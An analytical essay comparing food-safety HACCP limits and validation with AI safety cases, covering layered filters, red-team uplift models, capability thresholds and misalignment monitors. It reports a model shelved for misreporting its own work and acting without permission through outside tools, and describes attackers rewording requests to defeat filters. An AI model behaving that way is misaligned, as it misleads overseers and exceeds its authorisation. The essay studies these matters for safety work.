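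Dean Cliver, a professor emeritus of food safety, thinks that extending HACCP to foods such as raw meat and poultry ruined it. In *HACCP Is Dead*, a column for the Institute of Food Technologists, he recalls that the space programme looked for a step that would prevent or eliminate each hazard, often irradiation, and excluded foods that had none. When regulators later required HACCP plans for ordinary foods, companies had to name a critical control point for every hazard. Some redefined the term to mean a step that merely reduces the hazard to an acceptable level, and everyone accepted this until the next outbreak. Cliver argues that no process short of irradiation is certain to eliminate E. coli from raw minced beef or Salmonella from raw poultry.

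Cliver is right that a label can give false comfort, but he asks too much in wanting "zero-risk" meat. The FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Risk-Based Preventive Controls for Human Food*, a draft guide for manufacturers, notes that technically no treatment can reduce microbes to zero. A treatment that kills 99.999% of bacteria reduces 10,000 per gram to one in every ten grams. Even a good kill step therefore only reduces the hazard to an acceptable level, though the reduction is larger and more predictable than a weak control's.

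*Beyond HACCP* (Food Safety Magazine, 2002) makes a more practical version of the criticism. Some critical control points eliminate a hazard, while others only make it less likely or delay its growth, and most decision trees don't record which kind a team has found. Companies can also choose their points for convenience. Some plants classed nearly every important operation as general good practice and left metal detection, which a machine monitors automatically, as the only critical control point. An AI developer could similarly choose its output filter as the critical control point because the filter produces tidy logs, even if most of the danger lies elsewhere.

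Sperber, who co-wrote the history of HACCP, argues in an article quoted by OpEdNews that the method does not work all the way from farm to table. He says it developed in food processing because effective controls such as cooking and drying exist there.

### What US law added

The Food Safety Modernization Act became law in the United States in 2011 (Penn State Extension, *Understanding FSMA*). The FDA published its rule for human food in September 2015, and it remains in force (*Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls*, 2015, in the eCFR, the online federal code). The rule requires "preventive controls", which according to the FDA include controls at critical control points, "if there are any CCPs", and other controls appropriate for food safety. The other controls can include cleaning, keeping allergens separate, checking suppliers, and a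 recall plan, so a company without a kill step no longer has to claim that it has one.

The two kinds of control can be used together, as in making biscuits with nuts. Food Engineering's *How Preventive Controls Affect FDA Inspections* explains that large pieces of nut heat more slowly than the dough around them, so baking that makes the dough safe may leave pathogens in the nuts. The baker can validate the baking for the dough and require the supplier to deliver pathogen-free nuts.

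The law also covers companies that leave a hazard for someone else to remove. *Beyond HACCP* had criticized firms for relying on later steps outside their control without warning whoever carried them out. According to the State of Oregon, a company that relies on a customer to control a hazard now needs a documented agreement with that customer. An AI developer that expects deployers to check its model's medical answers could also put this in writing, though how the two should divide the work is a larger question.

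The drawback of this flexibility is that the FDA does not require companies to validate their cleaning, allergen controls, supplier checks or recall plan. That may be reasonable for cleaning, which the industry understands well, but it would be a poor rule to copy for AI, where few safeguards have a long record. Under such a rule, a developer could list a dozen preventive controls without evidence that any of them works. The reform also changed little for Cliver's own examples, because the FSIS, not the FDA, regulates raw beef and poultry.

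Ordinary software can control some hazards in an AI deployment by enforcing a precise rule, such as which patient's record the model may open. This is close to a kill step in food production, such as cooking, which destroys pathogens. Other hazards, such as help towards a weapon, depend on what a piece of text means. For these the developer needs several partial controls, as producers of raw chicken do because they have no kill step. A safety case should state which kind each control is, and should not imply that a filter is reliable by calling it critical.

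### Controls inside and outside the model

When several partial controls are available, it matters where each one is applied. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two traditions of safety work. "Upstream" safety concerns the model whatever its use, for example whether it can evade human control or explain how to make bombs. "Downstream" safety concerns a system in its setting, for example when engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Training a model to refuse is an upstream control, and the clinic's dose check is a downstream one.

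The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an association of AI developers, divides the members' safeguards into model-level and system-level mitigations and documents their known limitations. It leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture, which are the AI counterparts of a food plant's prerequisite programmes. A safety case that covered only the report's mitigations would therefore omit the basic measures that they depend on.

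Safety engineers in many industries also rank controls by strength, in a five-level scheme known as the hierarchy of controls. Its examples come from factories, but it is easy to apply to the clinic's wrong doses:

1. Elimination: the clinic doesn't let the model answer questions about doses.
2. Substitution: software copies the dose from the record into a fixed template, and the model writes only the rest of the reply.
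3. Engineering controls: software blocks any draft whose dose differs from the record.
4. Administrative controls: the manager tells clinicians to check every dose.
5. Personal protection: the reply asks patients to compare the dose with the label on their medicine.

The hierarchy favours controls that don't depend on anyone remembering to do something. It also helps to classify the model's standing instructions, which belong with the manager's instructions to staff rather than with engineering controls. Although they are part of the software, they work only if the model follows them. The hierarchy is only a guide, because a badly built dose check could be worse than a careful clinician.

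In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend trusting the AI model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means. If these outside controls are good enough, the whole system can be safe even when the model is not. Their reason is that critical systems such as aircraft may need to fail less than once in a billion demands, which nobody can show by testing alone. Engineers therefore also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for today's AI.

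Many guards need AI themselves. A self-driving car's guard has to recognise other vehicles, and the clinic's message sorter has to interpret "an elephant on my ribs" as something that may mean chest pain. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guarding each such guard with a simpler or different one until the last is conventional software. This works only if somebody can define the failure precisely enough for the last guard to detect it. Conventional software can check whether a dose differs from the record, but "the answer would help someone make a weapon" is too imprecise for it to apply.

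McDermid and colleagues warn about using a model to check its own answers, even though it can interpret them better than simple software can. If the model treats 50 mg as a normal dose when it writes a draft, it will probably do so again when it reviews the draft. The check therefore adds less protection than one would expect from its error rate alone.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that a developer has two filters and that each misses 5% of dangerous requests. If the filters fail independently, both miss a request 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, which is 0.25%. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, 25 get through. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

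Suppose two filters each miss 5% of dangerous requests, and 20% of each filter's misses have a shared cause, perhaps because both filters learned from the same examples and neither recognises requests in a rare language. Both filters miss all of the requests affected by the shared cause, which are one fifth of 5%, or 1%. The other 4% of misses are independent, so they coincide for 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of requests. In total, about 1.16% of dangerous requests get past both filters, or 116 in 10,000. That is more than four times the 25 that would get through if all misses were independent, although each filter's miss rate is 5% in both cases.

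In general, if each of two filters misses a share *m* of requests and a fraction *β* of those misses has a shared cause, together they miss about *βm* + ((1 − *β*)*m*)². The first term is usually much larger than the second. Adding a third filter with the same weakness would lower the combined miss rate only from 1.16% to about 1.01%, while keeping two filters and halving the shared fraction to 10% would lower it to 0.70%. The developer would therefore do better to train one of the filters on different examples than to add another copy.

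The developer can estimate the overlap by running both filters on the same dangerous requests and counting how many get past both. With 10,000 requests, a count of 116 is easy to distinguish from 25. Testing each filter on a separate set, however large, would accurately measure each filter's miss rate but not how often both miss the same request.

Attackers make even a measured overlap unreliable, because they don't choose requests at random. They can keep rewording a request until it passes both filters, and then reuse the wording. Tests of single filters give an idea of how much difference this could make. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which language models failed to detect 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 71% once testers had disguised them.

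People and software can also fail for the same reasons. If the screen shows a green tick beside drafts that passed the dose check, the clinician may look less carefully at those drafts, including ones the check should have stopped. The overlap in causes can also grow unnoticed, which is a reason to keep tracking whether controls remain effective after deployment, as Carlucci and colleagues recommend.

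### Layers that certify different things

Two filters in a row do the same job, so the system is safe if either one works. By contrast, a May 2026 position paper by Bensalem and colleagues proposes three layers of checks for AI agents, in which a language model plans and then acts through tools or machines. Each layer checks something the others can't, so all three have to work.

The paper's example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Before the robot observes its surroundings, the user layer checks the model's plan against the request and the home's rules. It would reject a plan that took the robot's cameras through a bathroom. The operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the current conditions. It blocks the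 visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. While the robot moves, the functional layer limits the force of its arm and stops the robot if a resident steps in front.

The order follows from when information becomes available. Someone planning the trip can't know that Room 15 will be in use, and someone looking at the corridor can't know that a resident will walk into it ten seconds later. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a single guardrail cannot certify all three kinds of safety. This conclusion is more modest than the paper's title suggests, because they would count one component that made the three checks at the right times as three layers with hidden boundaries. The argument supports checking at each stage, and separate components mainly make it easier for an outsider to test each check.

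Each layer has a contract: if an assumption holds, the layer guarantees a result with a stated probability. The guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next. For example, the operational layer assumes that the plan includes only authorised rooms, because the user layer has guaranteed it. The chain rule of probability then gives the chance that all three guarantees hold:

P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

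With the paper's illustrative figures, the probability that every guarantee holds is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. At least one guarantee would fail in about one task in seven, which is far too often for a care home, even if many of the failures hurt nobody. The rule doesn't require the layers to be independent, because each probability is conditional on what the earlier layers have let through.

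A strong layer cannot make up for a weak one here. If failing sensors reduced the middle figure from 0.94 to 0.783, the total would fall to about 0.71. Increasing both other figures to 0.99 would raise the total only to 0.77.

The conditional probabilities are hard to measure, so the paper also gives formulas that need less information. Suppose the layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time and nobody knows how the failures overlap. In the worst case they never coincide, so at least 77% of tasks are safe. Another formula adds the overlap between each pair of layers to that figure and gives 83%. The paper presents this as a minimum too, but it is a maximum, because the formula counts tasks in which all three layers fail as safe. The paper's exact calculation with the same figures gives 82.6%. The gap would be wider if one fault often disabled all three layers.

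The layers could plausibly share a fault if the same language model works inside several of them. A shared fault has the opposite effect on the arithmetic from the case with two filters. For given failure rates, failures that coincide fall on fewer tasks, so a higher percentage of tasks is completely safe. But that percentage can be misleading, because when all three layers fail together, nothing is left to stop the robot. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a model of the robot's movement that shares nothing with the language model. Using different language models in different layers would help less, since they learn from much of the same data.

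One of the three main problems the paper leaves open is how to estimate the probabilities. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so 1,000 steps from one task are not 1,000 independent tests, and the uncertainty grows as layers combine. Until someone solves this problem, Bensalem and colleagues regard their formulas as a target for certification rather than something a developer can certify today.

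Another problem arises when an assumption is only nearly true. Under an ordinary contract, even a small breach cancels the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken in proportion to the breach, but this requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning. Engineers can measure differences in time and distance, but nobody has an adequate measure for language.

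The last is communication between agents. The user layer checks that a request comes from an authorised person, but it does not check messages from other AI systems. These messages can mislead an agent even when they contain no openly malicious instruction. Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person. Without this layer, their guarantees would not cover a clinic whose model accepts medication changes from a hospital's model.

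## How a limit at a control point is set and justified

The clinic's critical control point for a patient with chest pain is the software that sorts incoming messages, and the clinic must now decide how well it has to work. If the clinic requires the software to catch 95% of urgent messages, it needs a reason to choose 95% over 90% or 99%. Food producers can explain where their cooking temperatures come from, but people who build or use AI systems usually find it harder to explain their limits.

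### Four kinds of limit

People use the words "limit" and "threshold" for four different things. An acceptable level of risk is the amount of harm somebody has decided to tolerate. To keep harm within that level, a plant sets a critical limit and a stricter operating limit for the readings at a control point. A capability threshold, a term from AI developers' safety policies, describes what a model can do before anyone adds safeguards. In the table, every figure except 165 °F is illustrative.

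| Kind of limit | Chicken plant | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level of risk | One illness in ten million servings | One patient a year who waits too long for urgent help |
| Critical limit | 165 °F inside the meat | Staff open every flagged message within 30 minutes |
| Operating limit | 170 °F | Staff open every flagged message within 20 minutes |
| Capability threshold | No exact equivalent | The model can help a beginner make a biological weapon |

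The closest thing to a capability threshold in food safety is the knowledge that raw chicken often carries Salmonella. That knowledge is enough to show that a plant needs to cook the chicken, but not to determine how hot the meat must get.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, uses capability thresholds to determine when safeguards are required. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it in September 2026 after strengthening its protections, according to the company's *Safety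 overview* (2026). The release did not break the framework's rule, which requires more safeguards at the Critical threshold but does not prohibit release.

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is used in place of an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, defines systemic risk to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This definition specifies how severe an event must be to count but not how likely it may be, so it would fit one such event a decade or one every thousand years.

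OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by setting levels of test performance in advance, then making a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. As a safety margin, it has treated some models as over the threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This is a sensible precaution, but the tests still measure capability rather than risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capability scores are only inputs to an estimate of risk. The scores often leave out who might misuse the model, whom they would target and how the harm would occur.

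OpenAI has since proposed that AI companies share capability thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It sees perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower value indicates a stronger model. Like temperature, it is a single number that a developer can track. But setting a safe limit on it would require knowing how much more dangerous a model becomes as its perplexity falls.

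### Why a cooking temperature is well founded

Microbiologists have that kind of knowledge about heat. At a constant temperature, heat kills roughly the same proportion of the remaining bacteria in each equal stretch of time. The time it takes to kill 90% of them is the D-value. If a plant holds food at that temperature for a time *t*, then

log reduction = *t* / D

where each log is a factor of ten. D also changes with temperature in a regular way. The z-value is the rise in temperature that makes D ten times shorter. If D is D₀ at a temperature T₀, then at a temperature T

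D = D₀ × 10^((T₀ − T) / z)

For beef patties, NACMCF gives the example of 155 °F for 16 seconds. It also mentions a 5-log reduction in Salmonella as an example of what a cooking process might have to achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that 16 seconds at 155 °F achieves exactly this reduction. D at 155 °F is then 16 / 5, or 3.2 seconds. Suppose also that z is 10 °F.

If the oven runs cool and the patties reach only 150 °F, D rises to 3.2 × 10^0.5, or about 10.1 seconds, so 16 seconds of heating gives a reduction of only 1.6 logs. About 2.6% of the bacteria survive instead of 0.001%, or about 2,600 times as many. The plant can also use the formula to find a safe alternative, such as heating to 165 °F, where D would be 0.32 seconds and the patties would get their 5-log reduction in 1.6 seconds.

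The limit therefore rests on a measured law that links temperature, which is easy to read, to the number of surviving bacteria, which is what matters. Because bacteria are so small, a microbiologist can put ten million Salmonella into one piece of meat, heat it and count the survivors, which amounts to ten million trials in a single test. Evaluators of an AI model get only one trial from each request. Microbiologists can also measure the first few tenfold reductions and calculate how long the next few would take, although the last survivors sometimes die more slowly than calculated.

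A plant still has to work out how the law applies to its own product. NACMCF lists what the beef-patty team needs to know: how many pathogens the raw meat probably contains, how well they resist heat, what affects the heating, and which part of the patty heats most slowly. Codex Alimentarius lets companies validate their limits with published research, mathematical models, official guidance or their own trials. If outside experts supplied the limit, the company should check that it fully applies to its product and process. Once production starts, the company should gather evidence that it can consistently stay within the limit.

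US rules set the limit for one common method of pasteurising milk at 161 °F for 15 seconds, as Newslow and Schmidt explain in *Hazard Analysis Critical Control Points (HACCP)*, a University of Florida guide. Most dairies therefore don't have to repeat the research behind the limit. If a pump with a regulator's seal controls the heating time, the dairy can treat temperature alone as the critical limit. Without the seal, it also has to monitor the time, because somebody could change it.

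Parts of an AI system can have limits that are just as well founded. Cardiologists have measured how a patient's chance of surviving a heart attack falls as treatment is delayed, so a doctor can justify a limit on how long a message about chest pain may wait. Because this evidence is about hearts, it holds whichever model the clinic uses. The clinic's dose check can also have an exact limit, because software can block every draft whose dose differs from the record. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks.

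Limits are harder to set for controls that have to judge what a text means. An operator could set the limit on a classifier's score, on the error rate in a test, on the error rate in live use, or on an estimate of risk calculated from tests of the safeguards.

### A classifier's score

A classifier is software that scores each message, say from 0 to 1, for how dangerous or urgent it seems. The operator sets a limit, and the software acts on any message that scores above it. Like an oven temperature, the score is available immediately and for every item. But a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of danger, and no scientific law links the score to harm. The operator therefore has to test the software on messages people have already labelled and count how many dangerous ones it catches at each limit.

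Suppose the clinic receives 50,000 messages a year, of which 250 report urgent symptoms. (All the figures for the clinic are illustrative.) With the threshold at 0.5, the sorter catches 240 of the urgent messages and also flags 2% of the ordinary ones, or about 1,000. Staff open about five flagged messages each working day, and ten urgent messages a year go into the two-day queue. With the threshold at 0.2, the sorter catches 248 urgent messages but flags 10% of the ordinary ones, so staff open about 21 a day. The lower threshold spares eight patients a year a dangerous wait but gives staff about 16 more messages to open each working day. Most clinics would probably accept that, but the choice depends on how they value patients' safety and staff time, which cannot be determined from the data.

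Food plants face a similar choice with metal detectors. Newslow and Schmidt report that many plants define the critical limit as the fragment size the detector rejects, while others prefer to define it as whether the detector is on. An AI developer should specify both kinds of limit for a filter, because a filter could run all year and still miss most dangerous requests if someone had raised its threshold.

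Rare hazards make the threshold much harder to set. Suppose one message in 100,000 is hazardous, and a filter detects 95% of hazardous messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million messages, the filter flags 95 of the 100 hazardous ones and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is correct.

If reviewers spent two minutes on each alert, they would need about 340 hours to find the 95 hazardous messages, and the classifier would still miss five others. Raising the detection rate to 99% would catch only four more. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help the reviewers more, because about one alert in 12 would then be correct. But with the same classifier, fewer false alarms usually mean more missed hazardous messages.

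A test set can hide this problem. If evaluators run the same filter on 10,000 hazardous and 10,000 harmless messages, it flags 9,500 of the hazardous ones and 10 of the harmless ones, so 99.9% of its alerts are correct. The figure is this high because the test contains a much larger share of hazardous messages than real traffic does. A developer who wants to limit the share of alerts that are wrong has to calculate it using the frequency of hazardous messages in live use.

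The right threshold also depends on what an alert triggers. Most users would tolerate a filter that blocks the answer to about one harmless message in a thousand, but the same filter would be intolerable if each alert led to a police report. A developer could therefore block answers at a fairly low score but require a much higher score and a human review before reporting anyone.

### What a clean test result proves

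An error rate on a test set is closer to what the operator cares about than a score. Suppose evaluators send *n* hazardous requests and the safeguards stop all of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

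The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the evaluators can be fairly confident that fewer than one hazardous request in 1,000 gets through. The food laboratory needed about 3,000 servings to catch a one-in-a-thousand contamination for the same reason. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*.

To support a limit of one failure in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. A microbiologist can support such a limit with a few measurements and a law for extrapolating from them, but an AI developer has no comparable law.

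The tests also have to be independent, and often they are not. Suppose evaluators write 300 requests and have software reword each one ten times. If the safeguards treat all the versions of a request alike, the evaluators have in effect run only 300 tests, and the upper bound is 1%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would give. Consecutive messages from one conversation cause the same problem, as do requests from a tester who always tries the same approach.

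Reusing a test set can also give a misleading result. If the developer finds five failures, trains the model on those five requests and runs the same test again, a result with no failures is little evidence of how the model will handle untested requests.

Even with independent tests, the upper bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers can keep rewording theirs. A failure rate that would be excellent for accidental errors can therefore be too high for deliberate attacks. If one wording in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, a person who tries 10,000 wordings chosen at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

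### Error rates in live use

Measuring errors in live use avoids the question of whether the test resembles reality, but somebody still has to check a sample of the outputs. The clinic could ask a pharmacist to check the doses in 3,000 sent replies, picked at random. If all of them were right, the upper bound would be one dangerous dose in 1,000 replies, or 50 a year. That was already the top of the clinic's estimated range, so the clinic would learn very little from checking 3,000 replies. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the pharmacist would have to find no errors in 30,000 replies, more than half of what the clinic sends in a year.

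Patient complaints are easier to collect, but they cover only the errors patients notice. Waiting for failures in live use would be reckless for a hazard such as help towards a biological weapon. A live error rate is therefore most useful for errors that are fairly common and not too harmful.

Live measurements also fluctuate, which affects how far the operating limit should be from the critical limit. Suppose the clinic adds 200 invented urgent messages to the queue every week and sets the critical limit at 95% detection. If the sorter's true detection rate is 96%, its weekly result will fall below 95% by chance in nearly one week in five. The clinic could use more test messages to reduce the fluctuation, or buy a sorter with a detection rate well above the limit. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, likewise advises food companies in its training slides to consider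 the monitoring device's sensitivity when they choose a critical limit.

### Turning safeguard tests into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate expected harm from test results. The developer protects an AI assistant by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, and banning suspicious accounts. It wants to show that the assistant does not increase expected harm by more than a threshold T, which it could express in deaths or dollars a year.

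Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. A red team, paid for defeating the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The results give a curve for each tester that relates time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add.

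The developer then puts these results into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The annual risk is

R = *a* × H × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and H is the harm from a successful one. (The paper writes D for this harm, which here would clash with the D-value.) The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends a time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is simply the average chance of success. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant at all, and the difference between them is the uplift. The paper's printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, evidently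 a misprint, since it would mean that a protected assistant could never add any risk.

Safeguards reduce the risk by making misuse take longer. Suppose a novice using the assistant without safeguards would need 60 days to reach a certain chance of success, and getting the same answers past the safeguards adds 40 days. The novice now needs 100 days, and many people would give up before then.

To see how the calculation works, suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and a success would cause $500 million of damage. Their average chance of success is 0.1% with no assistant, 1% with an unprotected one and 0.15% with a protected one. The expected damage is then $10 million, $100 million and $15 million a year. The unprotected assistant adds $90 million a year, and the protected one adds $5 million. If T were $8 million, the developer could release the protected assistant. (These figures are illustrative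 and do not come from the paper.)

The developer could also run the calculation backwards, finding the delay at which the uplift equals T and then requiring that the red team's measured delay never fall below it. This minimum delay would be like a minimum cooking temperature, with expected harm corresponding to the surviving bacteria.

Clymer and colleagues instead apply the limit, T, to the estimated risk. In their approach, the developer keeps testing after release and must act before the estimate exceeds T. Their simulation, which uses example figures, assumes that someone finds a way to defeat every safeguard at once. The risk then takes three months to exceed T, so they conclude that a developer who responds within one month would be quick enough in that case. This works as an operating limit if the developer notices the problem in time.

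Its weakness is the link between delay and harm. Laboratories have measured how fast heat kills bacteria, but the model's estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and people's patience come largely from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, the model assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that people ask a protected assistant for the same things, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one.

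Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the number of attempts, the damage and the added chance of success could each be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. In the example, the protected assistant might add anything from about $200,000 to $135 million a year. A developer could choose the most pessimistic value for every input, but Clymer and colleagues warn that excessive caution risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. They also expect the approach to work badly if a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or if there are too many routes to harm for one set of requests to represent.

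The model is uncertain, but it makes a developer's reasoning easier to challenge. A critic who thinks there would be 200 attempts a year, not 20, can change the number and check whether the conclusion still holds, which is impossible with wording like "sufficiently minimize".

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Tests and models can estimate the risk, but somebody has to choose the limit T. *Establishing AI risk thresholds* (Özcan) compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Companies then have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check them repeatedly.

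The agencies express the acceptable level in different ways. Food regulators often give companies a temperature and a time. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying suddenly in an accident. Medicines regulators have no single figure, because side effects that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug.

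Özcan finds that AI companies mainly govern themselves and that government oversight rests mostly on voluntary commitments. California and the European Union now have laws that cover the most advanced models, but under OpenAI's framework for complying with them, the company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

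A company's limit can also depend on its competitors. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. A poultry plant, by contrast, cannot lower its cooking temperature even if a competitor sells undercooked chicken.

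AI companies can object that a number written into law would soon be out of date. OpenAI considers its own original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker reason to let companies choose the acceptable level of harm, since the number of deaths the public will tolerate does not change with each new model. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with a level of risk set in advance. Developers would still do the technical work they know best, but they would no longer decide how much harm to allow from releases they profit from.

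### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, whose article also ran in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

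GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways, including on what OpenAI calls laziness. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised task and having it persist when it meets an obstacle. The clinic faces a similar trade-off when it sets the sorter's threshold, because reducing one kind of error can increase another. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

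Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the Wall Street Journal did not identify the two evaluations. The press reports also don't give the model's scores, the score it needed, or any evidence that a model with that score would be safe. This is like knowing that a batch of food failed a safety check without knowing its temperature, the critical limit or the research behind the limit.

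Jain's comparison with the predecessor suggests that OpenAI may partly use a relative standard, under which a new model must be no worse than the last one. Such a standard is easy to apply, but if the last model was unsafe, it allows the new one to be equally unsafe. It also requires running the same tests on both models. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Retesting the older model keeps a comparison fair, but an outsider cannot tell which versions OpenAI used in its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

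OpenAI announced its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, which is good evidence that its standard can stop a release even when this is awkward for the company. It is much weaker evidence that the standard is strict enough, since even a lax limit will stop the worst models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company also says it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

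Outsiders could judge the standard better if OpenAI published the required scores, and its reasons for them, before testing the next model. Publishing the test questions as well would be a mistake, because developers could then train a model to pass the test without making it any safer.

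## What monitoring can detect, and what happens when a limit is passed

A limit protects patients only if someone notices a breach in time to act. The clinic requires staff to open every flagged message within 30 minutes, so it needs a way to learn, even on a busy afternoon, that a message about chest pain has been waiting for 20 minutes.

### What a measurement has to do

Monitoring supports a safety claim if it measures something tied to the hazard, measures it often enough, and gives people time to prevent the harm. The clinic's dashboard might show that the sorting software is running and has handled 200 messages today, but it would show the same thing if the software had put every message in the slow queue. The age of the oldest unopened flagged message is a better measure, because delay endangers the patient. It doesn't cover urgent messages that the software failed to flag, so the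 clinic also needs its weekly test with invented urgent messages.

A week may be too long between tests. The clinic receives about five urgent messages a week, so if the sorter breaks just after Monday's test, about five patients could end up in the wrong queue before anyone finds out. A daily test would cut that to about one.

The time needed to prevent harm is the sum of the wait until the next measurement, the time to interpret it, the time for a person to respond, and the time for the response to take effect. This total must be shorter than the time between the hazard and the harm. If the limit is 30 minutes, an alert at 20 minutes leaves staff ten minutes to open the message. A fast alert doesn't help if it sounds at seven in the evening, when the office is empty.

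### A thermometer and a model that reads conversations

Staff can easily measure the age of a message. Hazards that depend on the meaning of a text are harder to measure, and some developers now have AI models read other models' conversations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains layer by layer. Simple classifiers called activation probes first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. An AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation, the model's written reasoning and its use of tools. If something looks suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a last automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

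A cook can check a thermometer in ice water, which is at 32 °F, but there is no such reference for a model that judges conversations. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, so the results depend on which cases it includes. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, monitors built on the model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two related models, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. The company did not publish the detection rates. A developer who replaces the model behind a monitor has to calibrate the monitor again.

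A reviewer can also judge only the material it is given. If it sees the clinic's draft but not the hospital's letter, it can't tell that a dose which was right last week is now wrong.

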